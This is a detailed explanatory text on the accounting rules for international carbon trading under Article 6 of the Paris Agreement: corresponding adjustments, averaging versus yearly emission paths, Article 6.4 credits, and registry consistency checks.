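When only the host adjusts, neither side counts the cut. The user can legitimately complain that it paid for the cut but is still 5 million tonnes above its target. If it makes up the difference at home, real emissions fall to 145 million tonnes, which is lower than the targets required.

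If neither country adjusts, the host keeps the emission cut, and the user pays but gets nothing towards its target. The cut is not claimed twice, so the two countries' total is correct. The total is the same when both adjust, so a correct total does not prove that either country recorded the trade. Checking that requires comparing the two countries' entries for the same units.

Many countries will both sell and buy. In the manual's example, a country emits 103 million tonnes in 2023, first transfers 550,000 tonnes and uses 320,000. Its balance is 103.23 million tonnes, slightly more than its emissions. In 2026 it emits 130 million tonnes, first transfers 265,000 and uses 320,000, so its balance is 129.945 million tonnes, slightly less than its emissions. From 2023 to 2030 it first transfers 3.833 million tonnes and uses 2.8 million, so its balances total 1.033 million tonnes more than its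 emissions.

### Different years, one NDC period

The two entries need not fall in the same year. The host adds the tonnes to the year in which the cut happened, and the user subtracts them from the year in which it uses them. Suppose the project in the example ran only in 2023, the user waited until 2026 to use the units, and the countries emitted 90 and 60 million tonnes in both years. The balances would be:

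- in 2023, 95 for the host and 60 for the user, or 155 together;
- in 2026, 90 for the host and 55 for the user, or 145 together.

Each year's sum is wrong by 5 million tonnes, but over the two years the balances add up to 300 million tonnes, the same as actual emissions. Adding up national balances for a single year can therefore be misleading even if every country has followed the rules.

For the errors to cancel out, both years have to count towards the same period. Paragraph 8 therefore requires the user to use mitigation outcomes within the NDC implementation period in which they occurred. According to the manual, this means the user's own period. A country whose NDC runs from 2021 to 2030 can use a cut made in 2029 towards that NDC but not towards its next one. Without this limit, a country could stock up on cheap units while its target was easy and use them to help meet a harder one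 later. Paragraph 7 also says that cooperative approaches must not lead to a net increase in emissions across the participating countries, within or between NDC periods. In Madrid, similar wording was still in square brackets.

Some units will remain unused when a period ends. The host has already added them to its balance, and under paragraph 8 it cannot subtract them later. As when only the host adjusts, national balances then add up to more than real emissions. Buyers who did not use their units in time bear the loss.

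A country whose NDC sets a target for 2030 alone also has to decide how trades from earlier years should affect its 2030 balance. Paragraph 7 lets it choose between an average and a yearly path.

### Resales

Units may be transferred several times before anyone uses them. If the host sells its 5 million tonnes to country B, and B resells them to country D, the host adds 5 million at the first sale, B makes no adjustment, and D subtracts 5 million when it uses them.

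B doesn't need to make an adjustment when it resells the units. Holding them gives it no claim, so buying them didn't lower its emissions balance and it has nothing to add back when it sells them. Leaving out resales also accommodates banks and trading firms, which may hold units for months and have no emissions balance to adjust.

B must still report its purchases, sales and holdings every year. The formula is reliable only if the unit D uses is the one the host first transferred and nobody else has already used it. A registry has to confirm both conditions by tracking the unit through each sale.

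### When the entries become final

Countries can correct what they reported for earlier years of the NDC period until their additions and subtractions become final. Under paragraph 12, this happens before reviewers begin work on the first biennial transparency report that covers the end of the period. In Glasgow, the Parties left the exact date for a later decision.

The accounts need a closing date because the host's addition and the user's subtraction must match. Otherwise, a host that found it was above its target could withdraw its addition after the user had passed review with its subtraction. The sum of the balances would then be 5 million tonnes too low, and there would be no further review to catch the error.

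### Cuts outside the host's NDC

The Parties took the strict side in the dispute over sectors that a host has left out of its target. Paragraph 13 requires an adjustment for ITMOs from cuts that the NDC covers, and paragraph 14 extends the same requirement to cuts that it does not cover. The rules give no grace period, and the Parties did not adopt the buffer registry that Müller and Michaelowa had proposed for sales from uncovered sectors.

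Because paragraph 8 applies all entries to covered emissions, the host has to make up for these sales with cuts elsewhere in its economy. In the earlier landfill example, the country's covered sectors exactly met its target, but it also sold 4 million tonnes from outside its NDC. It now has to cut another 4 million tonnes from its power stations, factories or cars.

This prevents a double claim and also lowers total emissions. The user can emit 4 million tonnes more than its target, but the landfills emit 4 million less, which offsets the increase. Because the host also makes an extra cut, total emissions end up 4 million tonnes lower than if the countries had met their targets without trading.

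The rule removes the incentive to keep a sector out of the next NDC, but it will also lead hosts to turn down some good projects. Under paragraph 15, the rule does not force any country to update its NDC.

Some early NDCs contain no numbers, only policies such as a promise to expand public transport. Under paragraph 10, a country with such an NDC adjusts the emissions in the categories that the policies and the traded activity affect. In its initial report, it also has to estimate the emission level that the relevant policies will produce, so that its emissions balance can be compared with that level.

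### Airlines, companies and other buyers that are not Parties

Paragraph 16 requires the same addition when a host authorizes cuts for "other international mitigation purposes". The term covers use in international schemes, such as the one for airlines, and any other purpose the host chooses, which can include companies' own climate claims. In these cases, no Party subtracts the tonnes that the host adds.

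Suppose the host that emits 90 million tonnes now authorizes 5 million for airlines, while the second country emits 60 million and buys nothing. Their balances are 95 million and 60 million, which add up to 155 million, although the two countries really emitted 150 million. In the earlier table, a total of 155 million meant that a user had forgotten its entry. Here it is correct, because the airlines subtract the 5 million in their own accounts. If their international flights emitted the 5 million tonnes they are offsetting, and no NDC covers those flights, real emissions including the flights are also 155 million.

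A company that buys units to offset its factories' emissions is in a different position, because some country's inventory already includes those emissions. The company subtracts the tonnes in its own climate report, but its home country does not subtract them from its balance. National balances therefore add up to more than real emissions. This does not harm the climate, because the host still has to make up for the tonnes it sold, but anyone adding up national balances needs to know how many tonnes went to such buyers. The guidance requires hosts to report that quantity separately.

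### Targets measured in other units

A country can also measure its progress in something other than tonnes, such as renewable electricity generated. Paragraph 1 lets countries trade in such units if they are consistent with the NDCs of both sides, and paragraph 9 sets out the accounting entries. These produce an "adjusted indicator" instead of an emissions balance. The signs are reversed, so the host subtracts what it has first transferred and the user adds what it has used.

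Say the host generates 40 terawatt-hours of renewable electricity and transfers 5 to a user that generates 20:

| Renewable electricity (terawatt-hours) | Host | User | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Adjusted under paragraph 9 | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Adjusted with the signs for tonnes | 45 | 15 | 60 |

In either unit, the entry must move the host away from its target and the user towards its own. The host therefore gives up its claim by raising its figure for emissions, which countries want to be low, or lowering its figure for renewable electricity, which they want to be high. The last row also adds up to 60, but there the host gains by selling and the user loses by buying.

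Paragraph 9 fits only indicators that a country wants to increase. The UNFCCC manual mentions a goal of reducing the area of continuously flooded rice fields, which emit methane, by 200 hectares a year. If a host measured progress by the hectares still flooded and subtracted what it sold, every sale would move it closer to its target, so it would instead have to count the hectares it had converted.

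A trade in megawatt-hours also doesn't specify how much carbon dioxide it represents. A terawatt-hour of solar power might avoid 0.8 million tonnes on a grid that runs mostly on coal, but almost none on one that runs mostly on hydropower. The guidance requires the countries to explain how they convert their unit into tonnes and to show that the method suits the place and time of the activity, but it gives no conversion factors. A trade that balances in megawatt-hours can therefore still raise emissions if the traded electricity avoided few emissions in the host country and lets the user put off replacing a coal plant.

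### Credits from the Article 6.4 mechanism

Under Article 6.4, a UN Supervisory Body approves the methods for calculating emission cuts, registers projects and approves the issuance of credits, after independent auditors have checked them. The work started slowly. UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* for the November 2025 session in Belém records that the Parties welcomed the first approved method, which covers landfill gas.

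Before Glasgow, Brazil argued that hosts should not have to adjust for Article 6.4 credits. Decision 3/CMA.3 makes the adjustment depend on authorization. The host tells the Supervisory Body whether it authorizes a project's credits for use towards NDCs, for other international mitigation purposes, or not at all. The mechanism's registry marks the authorized credits. These count as ITMOs, and the host adjusts for them at first transfer, as it would for any other ITMOs. According to EDF (2023), a fact sheet from the US group Environmental Defense Fund, the Article 6.2 guidance applies once a credit goes to another country.

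The mechanism also takes a share of the credits when it issues them. It sends 5 per cent to the Adaptation Fund, which helps vulnerable developing countries cope with climate change, and cancels at least 2 per cent so that trading lowers global emissions overall. The host has to adjust for these too. For a million authorized credits, the calculation is:

- 50,000 go to the Adaptation Fund, which can sell them;
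- 20,000 disappear, and nobody may ever use them;
- 930,000 go to the project's participants.

Once the participants' credits have also left the host country, the host has added a million tonnes to its emissions balance, but other countries and companies can claim at most 980,000. The remaining 20,000 tonnes are a net gain for the atmosphere if the cuts are real and the host's target is tight. UNFCCC's *Rules, modalities and procedures for the mechanism established by Article 6* (2024), agreed by the Parties in Baku, exempted projects in the least developed countries and small island states from the 5 per cent share.

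If the host does not authorize the credits, it makes no adjustment and counts the cut towards its own NDC. EDF calls these credits "unauthorized" and mentions that they can be used in the voluntary carbon market, where companies buy credits without a legal obligation. The Parties call them "mitigation contribution" credits in the Baku text. A company that buys one helps pay for a cut that the host country counts. No country may use these credits towards an NDC, and no airline may use them in the international offsetting scheme.

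This arrangement gives Brazil part of what it wanted, since a host can take part in the mechanism and keep all its cuts, but no other country can then count them. It also gives hosts time to decide, because the UNFCCC text from Baku lets a government authorize credits after the registry has issued them, as long as they have not yet been transferred in or out of the registry. The government must then adjust as if it had authorized them by the time of issuance, including for tonnes already sent to the Adaptation Fund or cancelled. After a transfer, a credit's new owner may already have made a claim based on the host keeping the cut, and a later authorization could let a second owner claim the same tonnes.

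### Inflated credits and weak targets

An adjustment moves the claim to an emissions cut from one country to another, but has no effect on whether the cut happened. Suppose the project in the two-country example saved only 2 million tonnes, but its developers exaggerated the savings and the host authorized and transferred 5 million. The host now emits 93 million tonnes instead of 90. Its balance is 93 + 5 = 98, and the user's is 60 − 5 = 55. The balances add up to 153 million tonnes, which matches real emissions of 93 + 60, even though three fifths of the credits represent no actual cut.

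Whether this harms the climate depends on the host's target. If the target is 95 million tonnes, the host is 3 million over and has to make real cuts to replace the false ones. If it is 100 million, the host complies without doing anything more, and the host and user together emit 153 million tonnes while both report meeting their targets. Without the trade, they would have emitted 150 million, with 95 million from the host and 55 million from the user, which would have cut its own emissions to meet its target.

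With a target of 100 million tonnes, the host would not need a project. It could sell its 5 million spare tonnes, known as hot air, and the two countries would together emit 155 million tonnes. The adjustment stops the host from also counting those 5 million tonnes toward its own target, but it cannot make up for a target that was too easy.

The guidance sets quality requirements for ITMOs. They must be additional, and countries must describe how they set cautious baselines, below business as usual. The Supervisory Body checks whether Article 6.4 credits meet these requirements, while the participating governments judge this themselves for other trades under Article 6.2. Expert reviewers examine whether the governments' reports are consistent with the guidance, but under the UNFCCC manual they do not review the adequacy of the NDC, the authorization or the cooperative approach.

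The Glasgow text also has no counterpart to Kyoto's commitment period reserve, the minimum balance that kept sellers from selling too much. Paragraph 17 refers to "safeguards and limits" that the Parties would set later. By April 2025 they had set none, and according to the manual they are not expected to take up the matter before the review of the guidance that starts in 2028. Until they set some, a host can sell more than it can spare, and the shortfall may appear only in its report on the end of its NDC period, after the user has counted the tonnes.

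## Targets for a single year: averaging or a yearly path

The Glasgow formula gives a country an emissions balance for every year, but most countries have a target for only one year. *Averaging or multi-year accounting* (Siemons and Schneider, 2022) describes this as a considerable challenge for countries that trade in ITMOs. A country with a 2030 target is assessed on its 2030 balance, but it can sell ITMOs in any year of its NDC implementation period.

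Suppose a host has a 2030 target in an NDC that runs from 2021 to 2030. A project lets it sell 1 million tonnes a year from 2021 to 2029 and then closes. If the host adjusts its 2030 emissions only for that year's sales, it adds zero, and none of the 9 million tonnes it sold counts against its target. A count of AI chips on a single date would likewise miss capacity rented out earlier in the year.

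A user with a single-year target could exploit the same gap by buying the 9 million tonnes, saving them up and subtracting them all in 2030. If it had emitted 9 million tonnes more than planned in each of the ten years, it would cover an excess of 90 million tonnes with 9 million ITMOs.

### The two methods

Paragraph 7(a) of the Glasgow guidance gives these countries two ways to account for the earlier years. Each country must choose one and use it throughout the NDC period.

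Under the first method, the country draws up an indicative path of yearly emissions that leads to its target, or a budget for the whole period. It then adjusts each year's emissions for everything it first transferred or used that year. The host in the example adds 1 million tonnes in each year from 2021 to 2029 and nothing in 2030, for a total of 9 million. The path is used only for accounting and does not change the NDC. Countries whose NDCs cover several years do much the same under paragraph 7(b), and also add up their adjustments at the end.

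The second method is averaging. Each year the country divides the ITMOs it has transferred so far by the number of years that have passed, and reports the result as an "indicative" adjustment. Only the average for the target year counts in the end. The host reports 1 million tonnes for every year up to 2029, and for 2030 it calculates

9 million ÷ 10 = 0.9 million tonnes,

which it adds to its 2030 emissions. A user averages the units it uses in the same way. The user that saved up 9 million ITMOs could therefore subtract only 0.9 million tonnes in 2030, and it would need 90 million ITMOs to cover a gap of 9 million.

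### Do the two accounts match?

Now pair the host with a user whose target covers all ten years. The user subtracts the full 9 million tonnes.

| Host's method (million tonnes) | Host adds, counted towards its target | User subtracts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 sales only | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Yearly path | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Averaging | 0.9 | 9 | 8.1 |

Only the yearly path gives matching entries. Adding up the indicative adjustments doesn't fix the mismatch under averaging, because nine entries of 1 million and one of 0.9 million total 9.9 million.

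The defence of averaging is that the 0.9 million tonnes should stand for all ten years. If the host had to keep its emissions 0.9 million tonnes lower every year, it would give up 9 million in total, as much as the user subtracts. But its target applies only to 2030. What happens to the climate depends on what the host does in the years before:

- If it leaves its other policies alone, the project's cuts make up for the user's 9 million tonnes. The host also has to cut an extra 0.9 million in 2030, so total emissions end up 0.9 million lower than without the trade.
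- If it lets other emissions rise by 9 million tonnes between 2021 and 2029, it still meets its target, and total emissions end up 8.1 million higher.

Timing matters more if the host sells nothing until 2030 and then sells 9 million tonnes at once. The average is again 0.9 million, but the project lowers the host's 2030 inventory by the full 9 million. The host adds back only 0.9 million and counts the other 8.1 million towards its own target. The user also counts that 8.1 million, so it is claimed twice even though both countries have followed the guidance.

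### Rising and falling sales

*Averaging or multi-year accounting* (Schneider and Siemons 2021), a longer study with the same title from the German research institute Öko-Institut, works through such cases systematically. Its model has one host country and one user country. Each has a 2030 target of 10 million tonnes and, without trade, would emit 10 million tonnes every year from 2026 to 2030. They trade 10 million ITMOs over the five years, in yearly amounts that rise, stay level or fall. The model assumes that every credit represents a real cut, neither target contains hot air, and both countries do whatever is needed to meet their targets. Any extra emissions must therefore come from the accounting.

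With averaging, each country adjusts its 2030 emissions by 2 million tonnes, whatever the pattern:

| ITMOs per year, 2026 to 2030 | Host in 2030: emissions / balance | User in 2030: emissions / balance |
|---|---|---|
| Rising from 0 to 4 million | 6 / 8 | 14 / 12 |
| Level at 2 million | 8 / 10 | 12 / 10 |
| Falling from 4 million to 0 | 10 / 12 | 10 / 8 |

A host with rising sales ends up 2 million tonnes below its target, because it cut 4 million in 2030 and added back only 2 million. It could relax its climate policies and emit 2 million tonnes more in 2030, or 5 million more over the five years if it relaxed them gradually. It could also sell another 10 million ITMOs not backed by any cuts, since only a fifth of those would count in its 2030 balance. A user with falling purchases gains in the same way. In the other two uneven cases, the country is worse off, because it has to find 2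 million tonnes of reductions beyond what its trade accounts for.

With yearly paths, every country in the model stays at 10 million every year, because each year's adjustment equals that year's effect on emissions.

Each country can have any of the three patterns and either method, which makes 36 combinations. When both countries use a yearly path, total emissions never change. Among the 27 combinations in which at least one country averages, Schneider and Siemons found that emissions rise in nine, fall in nine and stay the same in nine.

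Because of that symmetry, the errors would cancel out across many trades if governments picked their methods at random, but a government can usually guess whether its trade will grow. A host does better with averaging if it expects its sales to rise, and with a path if it expects them to fall. The reverse is true for users. If every country picks the method that favours it, emissions rise in five of the nine pairings of patterns and fall in none.

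Rising sales are also more likely for many host countries. Schneider and Siemons expect airlines' demand for credits to increase considerably. Most of the countries that could supply these credits have single-year targets. If those countries use averaging, they can count part of the cuts airlines have paid for toward their own targets.

The choice can decide whether a country meets its target. The Pacific Alliance's *SGT-MRV Workshop Series on Article 6 (Workshop 2)*, training material for government experts in Latin America, describes an imaginary seller, Pacifica, with a target of 360 million tonnes for 2030. It emits 331 million tonnes that year. Its sales grow from 10 million tonnes of cuts made in 2021 to 30 million made in 2030, and total 240 million over the ten years, an average of 24 million a year. With a yearly path, Pacifica adds the 30 million for 2030 to its emissions, which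 gives 361 million, and it misses its target. With averaging, it adds 24 million instead, which gives 355 million, and it meets the target.

### A cold winter in the target year

Averaging also makes the whole period's trade depend on one year's weather and economy. Schneider and Siemons give the example of a user whose emissions without trade would be 9 million tonnes in 2027, 11 million in 2030 and 10 million in the other years. With a yearly path, the lower emissions in 2027 offset the higher emissions in 2030, and the user needs no extra ITMOs. With averaging, 2027 doesn't count, so the user has to cover 1 million extra tonnes in 2030. This takes 5 million more ITMOs, because only a fifth of them count in that year. In a ten-year NDC period it would take 10 million.

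A host country, by contrast, can benefit from chance. If a recession lowers its 2030 emissions by a million tonnes, it can sell 5 million more ITMOs without cutting anything. Neither country knows the final number until it has compiled its inventory for the target year, after the period has ended. Cautious governments might sell fewer ITMOs than they could or buy more than they need, which would help the climate. Others, on finding that they had room to sell more, might look for old projects whose cuts they could still sell.

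The European Union has to choose a method for its 2040 target, which allows international credits worth up to 5 per cent of its 1990 net emissions, or about 236 million tonnes. Schneider and Moosmann (2026), in *Using international carbon credits towards the EU 2040 target*, calculate what each method would require. If the EU cuts its own emissions by 89 per cent instead of the promised 90, it will be about 47 million tonnes short in 2040. Under averaging, it would have to use about 235 million ITMOs, five times the shortfall, between 2036 and 2040. Under a yearly path, it would use 47 million for 2040 and, for each earlier year, only enough to close that year's gap.

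If 2040 emissions then turned out 50 million tonnes higher than expected, the EU would need 250 million more ITMOs under averaging and 50 million more under a yearly path. A surprise of that size is quite possible. The EU's energy emissions fell by more than 200 million tonnes in a single year during the financial crisis and again in the pandemic, and the net balance of its forests and land changed by 53 million tonnes between 2016 and 2017.

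For a user whose purchases grow, averaging is the stricter method. Climate & Company (2025), a think tank, describes a scenario in which the EU's yearly use of credits rises from 141 million to 232 million tonnes, for a total of about 932 million. With averaging, the total would be 1,160 million, which the think tank treats as a legal upper bound. If the extra credits represented real emission reductions, global emissions would be lower. Schneider and Moosmann still advise both the EU and its partner countries to use yearly paths, because of the risks from rising sales and unpredictable emissions in the target year.

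### The case for letting countries choose

Supporters of free choice can point out that the Paris Agreement lets each country decide what to promise. If a government has promised a result only for 2030, a yearly path comes close to adding promises for earlier years, such as 2026. The Parties also kept the Madrid draft's assurance on this point in the Glasgow decision.

Averaging is also simple, as Schneider and Siemons accept. A country can use it without working out what its emissions should be in every year of the period, which matters to governments that struggle to measure even their current emissions.

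A path also works only if the government sets it honestly. In the model, an accurate path stays at 10 million tonnes a year, or 50 million over the period. If the host declares a path that falls from 14 million to 10 million, the total rises to 60 million. It can then emit 10 million a year, as it would have anyway, and sell 10 million tonnes of hot air. Schneider and Siemons suggest a straight line for every country as the most objective rule, but the result would still depend on where the line starts, and governments could argue for starting it at actual emissions or at an earlier target.

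The argument from sovereignty doesn't hold once a host sells. Until then, its choice of method affects only its own account, but after a sale another country subtracts tonnes on the assumption that the host has given them up. No country has to trade, and paragraph 7 already requires those that do to make adjustments that are "representative" and to avoid a net increase in emissions. Averaging meets that standard when sales are level, but a host whose sales rise steeply can use it to count some of the cuts it has sold toward its own target.

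The practical objections are harder to dismiss, and Schneider and Siemons took them into account in their recommendations. They proposed international guidance on how to draw paths. They also proposed removing averaging or allowing it only for a limited time, for example until 2030. From 2031, countries could set targets that cover several years. They suggested dropping budgets too, because a government with an unused budget may expect to sell it. They thought requiring both partners to use the same method would help, but not enough. In their model, two countries that both average still change total emissions in six of nine cases.

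### Where the rules stand

The Parties kept paths, budgets and averaging in the Glasgow guidance. According to the UNFCCC text, they asked their technical advisers to recommend, by November 2022, how to set paths and budgets and how a country that averages could show that its average is representative. Such a country would have had to measure how far each year's trade differed from the average. For the host with sales rising from zero to 4 million, this would have shown that the average was unrepresentative.

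The guidance does not specify whether a country's balance must stay at or below its path every year, or whether years below the path can offset years above it. Pacifica's balance is above its path in nine of its ten years, and officials at the workshop are asked whether that feels important, given that the path is only indicative. Schneider and Moosmann report that the Parties had planned a work programme on the question but dropped it in Baku in 2024. They suggest that the EU agree with each partner country to compare totals for the whole period.

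The Parties will begin to review the guidance in 2028 and are due to finish by 2030. An early draft from the Glasgow conference, which the UNFCCC published on 1 November 2021, had scheduled the review for 2026 to 2028. The review is to consider other methods, as well as guidance for a single method that would apply from 2031. The campaign group Carbon Market Watch (2025) expects no negotiations on the Article 6.2 rules before the review. Countries whose NDCs end in 2030 can therefore use either method for the whole period.

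The problem would shrink if new NDCs covered every year and stated their targets in comparable terms. Governments discussed the "features" of NDCs in November 2026 at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey. *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that the EU, the United Kingdom and other developed countries, along with small island states and the least developed countries, wanted guidance to make future NDCs quantifiable and comparable. China, speaking for a group of like-minded developing countries, replied that NDCs were not meant to be added up and that comparing them would be "intrusive". The African and Arab groups also opposed new guidance. Egypt said that drafting NDCs was a matter of national sovereignty, and argued that a country could adopt the most complicated features and still have no ambition.

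The Parties reached no consensus, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026). Under the conference's draft rules of procedure, the item automatically goes on the agenda of the next session, in 2027.

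## Registries, reports and consistency checks, 2022 to 2026

Whichever method a country uses for its target year, it has to know which tonnes it has transferred and which it has used, and its trading partners have to be able to check. Under Kyoto, the International Transaction Log approved every transfer between countries before it took effect. Under Article 6.2, which has no such log, each country keeps its own records and reports from them, and the UNFCCC secretariat then compares what different countries have reported about the same trades.

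### One tonne through the records

Suppose new kilns at a cement factory in country A prevent 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2025. In 2026, country B buys all of those tonnes and uses them towards its NDC. How would someone trace one of them?

The first record is the authorization, and A files a copy of it with the secretariat. A also needs a registry. It can run its own, use someone else's, or ask for an account in an international registry that the secretariat is supposed to provide. Any of these has to record the tonne's authorization and first transfer, and then any resale, use or cancellation.

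Each tonne has a unique identifier that shows at least the country, the year of the cut, the type of activity and the sector. A simplified, invented example is "A-2025-industry-kilns-000001", with the final number running from 000001 to 100000 across the whole purchase. Registries and reports can then list a block of tonnes by its first and last numbers. Decision 6/CMA.4, from the 2022 UNFCCC conference in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, clarified that the year in the identifier is the calendar year in which the cut happened. B's tonnes therefore remain 2025 tonnes although B bought them in 2026, so B may use them only in the NDC period that includes 2025.

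Each country also submits an initial report that shows it qualifies to take part, expresses its NDC in figures, names its accounting method and describes the kiln deal as a whole. If A later starts another arrangement with a different buyer, it updates its report.

Each country must report individual tonnes in an annual electronic table by 15 April of the following year. By 15 April 2027, A lists the block as first transferred, and B lists it as acquired and used. Each country must also list what it still holds and what it has cancelled. The secretariat enters both tables in the Article 6 database, where it can compare them, and publishes the non-confidential parts on a website called the centralized accounting and reporting platform.

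A and B report the tonne again, as part of a total, in their biennial transparency reports covering 2026, which are due by the end of 2028. They set out their adjustments and emissions balances in an annex to these reports. The annex could easily contradict the annual tables if a country corrected one and not the other. According to the UNFCCC, the Parties therefore clarified in Belém in 2025 that the annex must reflect the most recent annual information.

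| Record | Who enters it | When | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | The authorizing government | When it authorizes | The public, on the platform |
| Registry entry | The registry's administrator | At each event | Account holders and the government, and others if the registry allows |
| Initial report | Each participating government | By authorization, or with the next transparency report | The public, except confidential parts |
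| Annual table | Each participating government | By 15 April of the next year | The public, except confidential parts |
| Result of the consistency check | The secretariat | After a table arrives | The countries concerned and the public |
| Annex to the transparency report | Each participating government | Every two years | The public, except confidential parts |
| Review report | A team of experts | After each review | The public, except confidential parts |

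The secretariat does not check whether the block is in A's registry. Its database contains what governments have reported, so if A's officials copy a number wrongly, the database will hold the wrong number until someone notices.

A country may mark information as confidential, and the secretariat then leaves it off the platform. Under decision 6/CMA.4, the country "should" give its basis for protecting the information, but it is not required to. Hiding the price B paid does not affect the accounting, but if B hides the quantity or the identifiers, journalists and other governments can no longer tell whether its entries match A's and have to rely on the secretariat's check.

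### Sharm el-Sheikh and Dubai

The Glasgow guidance named most of these records but left many details open. In Sharm el-Sheikh, the Parties adopted rules for tracking and expert review, outlines for the initial report and the annex to the transparency report, and a training programme for reviewers. The annual table was still a draft, and the Parties encouraged governments to test it and send comments by April 2023.

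They also set deadlines for the secretariat:

- an interim way to submit reports by January 2023;
- the international registry by 2024, with a stopgap until it worked;
- a test version of the database and platform by June 2024, and the first full version by June 2025.

The planned platform included a "pre-consistency check", which a government could run on its table before submitting it, to catch errors such as a mistyped identifier. The Parties strongly encouraged governments to use it but did not require them to, and the secretariat would still run the official check afterwards. The tool checks reports of trades that have already taken place.

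The Parties asked for a manual with examples of what to report, on condition that expert reviewers not use or refer to it. Governments that wanted the guidance to stay flexible had reason to insist on this condition, because examples can easily become requirements. As a result, two countries can describe similar trades differently without either breaking a rule.

The next conference, in Dubai in 2023, had a long list of questions to consider. These were whether a host could change an authorization after issuing it, and in what order the initial report, its review and the first annual table should come. Countries also had to consider how the secretariat would notify them of inconsistencies, what would happen if a country did not respond, how reviewers should treat confidential information, and what the international registry should be able to do.

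The Parties did not agree on specific guidance for Article 6.2 in Dubai and, according to the UNFCCC, sent the unfinished work back to their technical advisers for another year. The United States favoured light rules that left much to the trading partners, while the European Union and a number of African and Latin American countries wanted firmer rules on authorizations and review.

Both positions had merit. Countries could already trade under the Glasgow guidance without a further decision, and each new requirement would burden governments with few staff the most. But a buyer that did not know whether the host country could withdraw an authorization was taking a risk it could not price. Countries that had started early were also setting up their own procedures, which later rules might contradict.

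### Units or records

The registry dispute began over what an ITMO is. It can be an amount in an account book, as when a government records that it has transferred 100,000 tonnes from its kilns to B. Or it can be a unit, an electronic object with its own serial number that is held in one account at a time, as Kyoto's allowances were.

Under the first model, the international registry only keeps records. The credits may be in a private crediting programme's registry, and the government's account shows how many the government has authorized and transferred, with their serial numbers. Under the second model, the international registry issues units and moves them from A's account to B's.

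The difference matters if the kilns' owner sells the same 100,000 credits to both B and an airline. If the credits are units in a common registry, the second sale fails because the units have already left the owner's account. If the registry only keeps records, B's government and the airline's scheme can both record 100,000 tonnes, and nobody notices until someone compares the entries. A well-run private registry would also stop the second sale, but the protection would then come from that private registry.

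Supporters of tradable units could also argue that a UN registry with full functions would be fairer to poor countries. A rich country can build its own trading registry, but without a UN one, a poor country might have to depend on its buyer's registry or a private company's.

The objection was that a unit issued in a UN registry could look like a UN-approved credit, even though no UN body checks under Article 6.2 whether the kilns really saved 100,000 tonnes. Some governments also saw no reason to pay for a trading system when private and national ones existed. If the accounting needs only the number of tonnes first transferred and used, records can supply it.

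In Baku in 2024, the Parties agreed on a registry system with two layers. The international registry tracks ITMOs, and countries can ask the secretariat for optional additional services, including issuing units. The Parties also provided for a connection to the registry of the Article 6.4 mechanism, whose credits are units and go through UN checks.

This gives poorer countries access to units without requiring every country to use them. But a cross-border trade can still begin in a registry that issues units and end in one that only records amounts. The connection between the two registries is then as important as either registry. In 2022 the Parties had already asked the secretariat to publish technical standards for exchanging data, and they also set up a voluntary forum where registry administrators can share their experience.

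The secretariat wrote a procedure for the international registry and the additional services. In Belém, the Parties told it to consult that forum and to revise the procedure "if necessary" to match their earlier decisions. This instruction suggests that some disagreement remained over whether the procedure already matched them.

### Changing an authorization

Decision 4/CMA.6, in the UNFCCC report on the Baku conference, requires each authorization to state terms such as its duration and permitted uses, which reviewers can compare with later reports. The decision also settled the question that worried buyers most, how long they can rely on those terms, by setting a rule for changes to authorizations.

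Say A has authorized a million tonnes of emission cuts from its kilns and has made the first transfer of 100,000 of them when a new government takes office. The new ministers find that A is likely to miss its own target, so they withdraw the authorization. They can do this for the 900,000 tonnes not yet transferred, and A keeps those cuts and makes no adjustment for them. The 100,000 tonnes normally stay authorized, and A must still add them to its emissions.

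The word "normally" is there because the participating countries can agree otherwise in the terms of the authorization, if they state in advance when a change may affect transferred tonnes and how they will avoid double counting. For example, they might allow changes in cases of fraud. If A then took back 20,000 tonnes that B had already used, B would have to reduce its subtraction by 20,000 tonnes. Otherwise both countries would claim the same cuts.

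The Baku rule puts the risk of overselling on the host, which can better estimate its own emissions. If hosts could withdraw transferred tonnes whenever their own targets became difficult, buyers would lose their purchases in the years when cuts were scarce. A host still has a respectable reason to want more freedom than the rule allows, since it may have sold too much because its officials misjudged how fast emissions would fall, and the Paris Agreement leaves it responsible for its NDC.

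The choice of first transfer therefore affects both the size of the host's adjustment and its ability to change or withdraw an authorization. When a host sells for airline offsetting and has chosen authorization as the first transfer, the tonnes are first transferred at the moment they are authorized. The host cannot change or withdraw the authorization after that unless the terms allow it.

For tonnes authorized both for NDCs and for other purposes, the Parties added a rule that the earlier event counts, which can have a similar effect. Suppose A has named issuance as the event for other purposes. It issues the tonnes in March, tries to change the authorization in June and transfers the tonnes to B in September. Under the Baku rule, the first transfer took place in March, so A's change comes too late. It would have been in time if only the international transfer counted.

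### A gap of 20,000 tonnes

Suppose that by 15 April 2027 A reports 100,000 tonnes first transferred, as before, but B reports using 120,000. A's block ends at number 100000 and B's at 120000.

The secretariat's software first checks each table by itself for missing fields, impossible dates and quantities that do not match the range of identifiers. B's table passes because its block does contain 120,000 identifiers. The software then compares the tables of countries that take part in the same arrangement, and finds that B has used identifiers 100001 to 120000, for which A has reported no first transfer.

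A gap in the other direction would not necessarily be an error. If A had transferred 120,000 tonnes and B had used 100,000, B might be keeping the rest for next year. For any block of identifiers, the tonnes used, cancelled and still held should add up to the tonnes first transferred, so the check has to cover holdings as well. Comparing only the two totals would sometimes produce false alarms and could also miss real errors. If A had transferred numbers 1 to 100000 and B had used numbers 50001 to 150000, both would report 100,000 tonnes, but A would not have transferred half of the tonnes B used.

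If neither country corrects its figure, A adds 100,000 tonnes to its balance and B subtracts 120,000. Together their balances come out 20,000 tonnes below their real emissions:

| What the countries do | A adds | B subtracts | Sum of balances compared with real emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000 | 120,000 | 20,000 too low |
| B lowers its figure | 100,000 | 100,000 | Equal |
| A raises its figure | 120,000 | 120,000 | Equal |

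The software cannot determine which correction is right. A clerk in B may have typed a wrong digit, or A's registry may have recorded a late sale of 20,000 tonnes after the ministry had compiled its table. Someone may also have sold B 20,000 tonnes of reductions that no kiln had made. In that case, A could still make the accounts balance by raising its figure.

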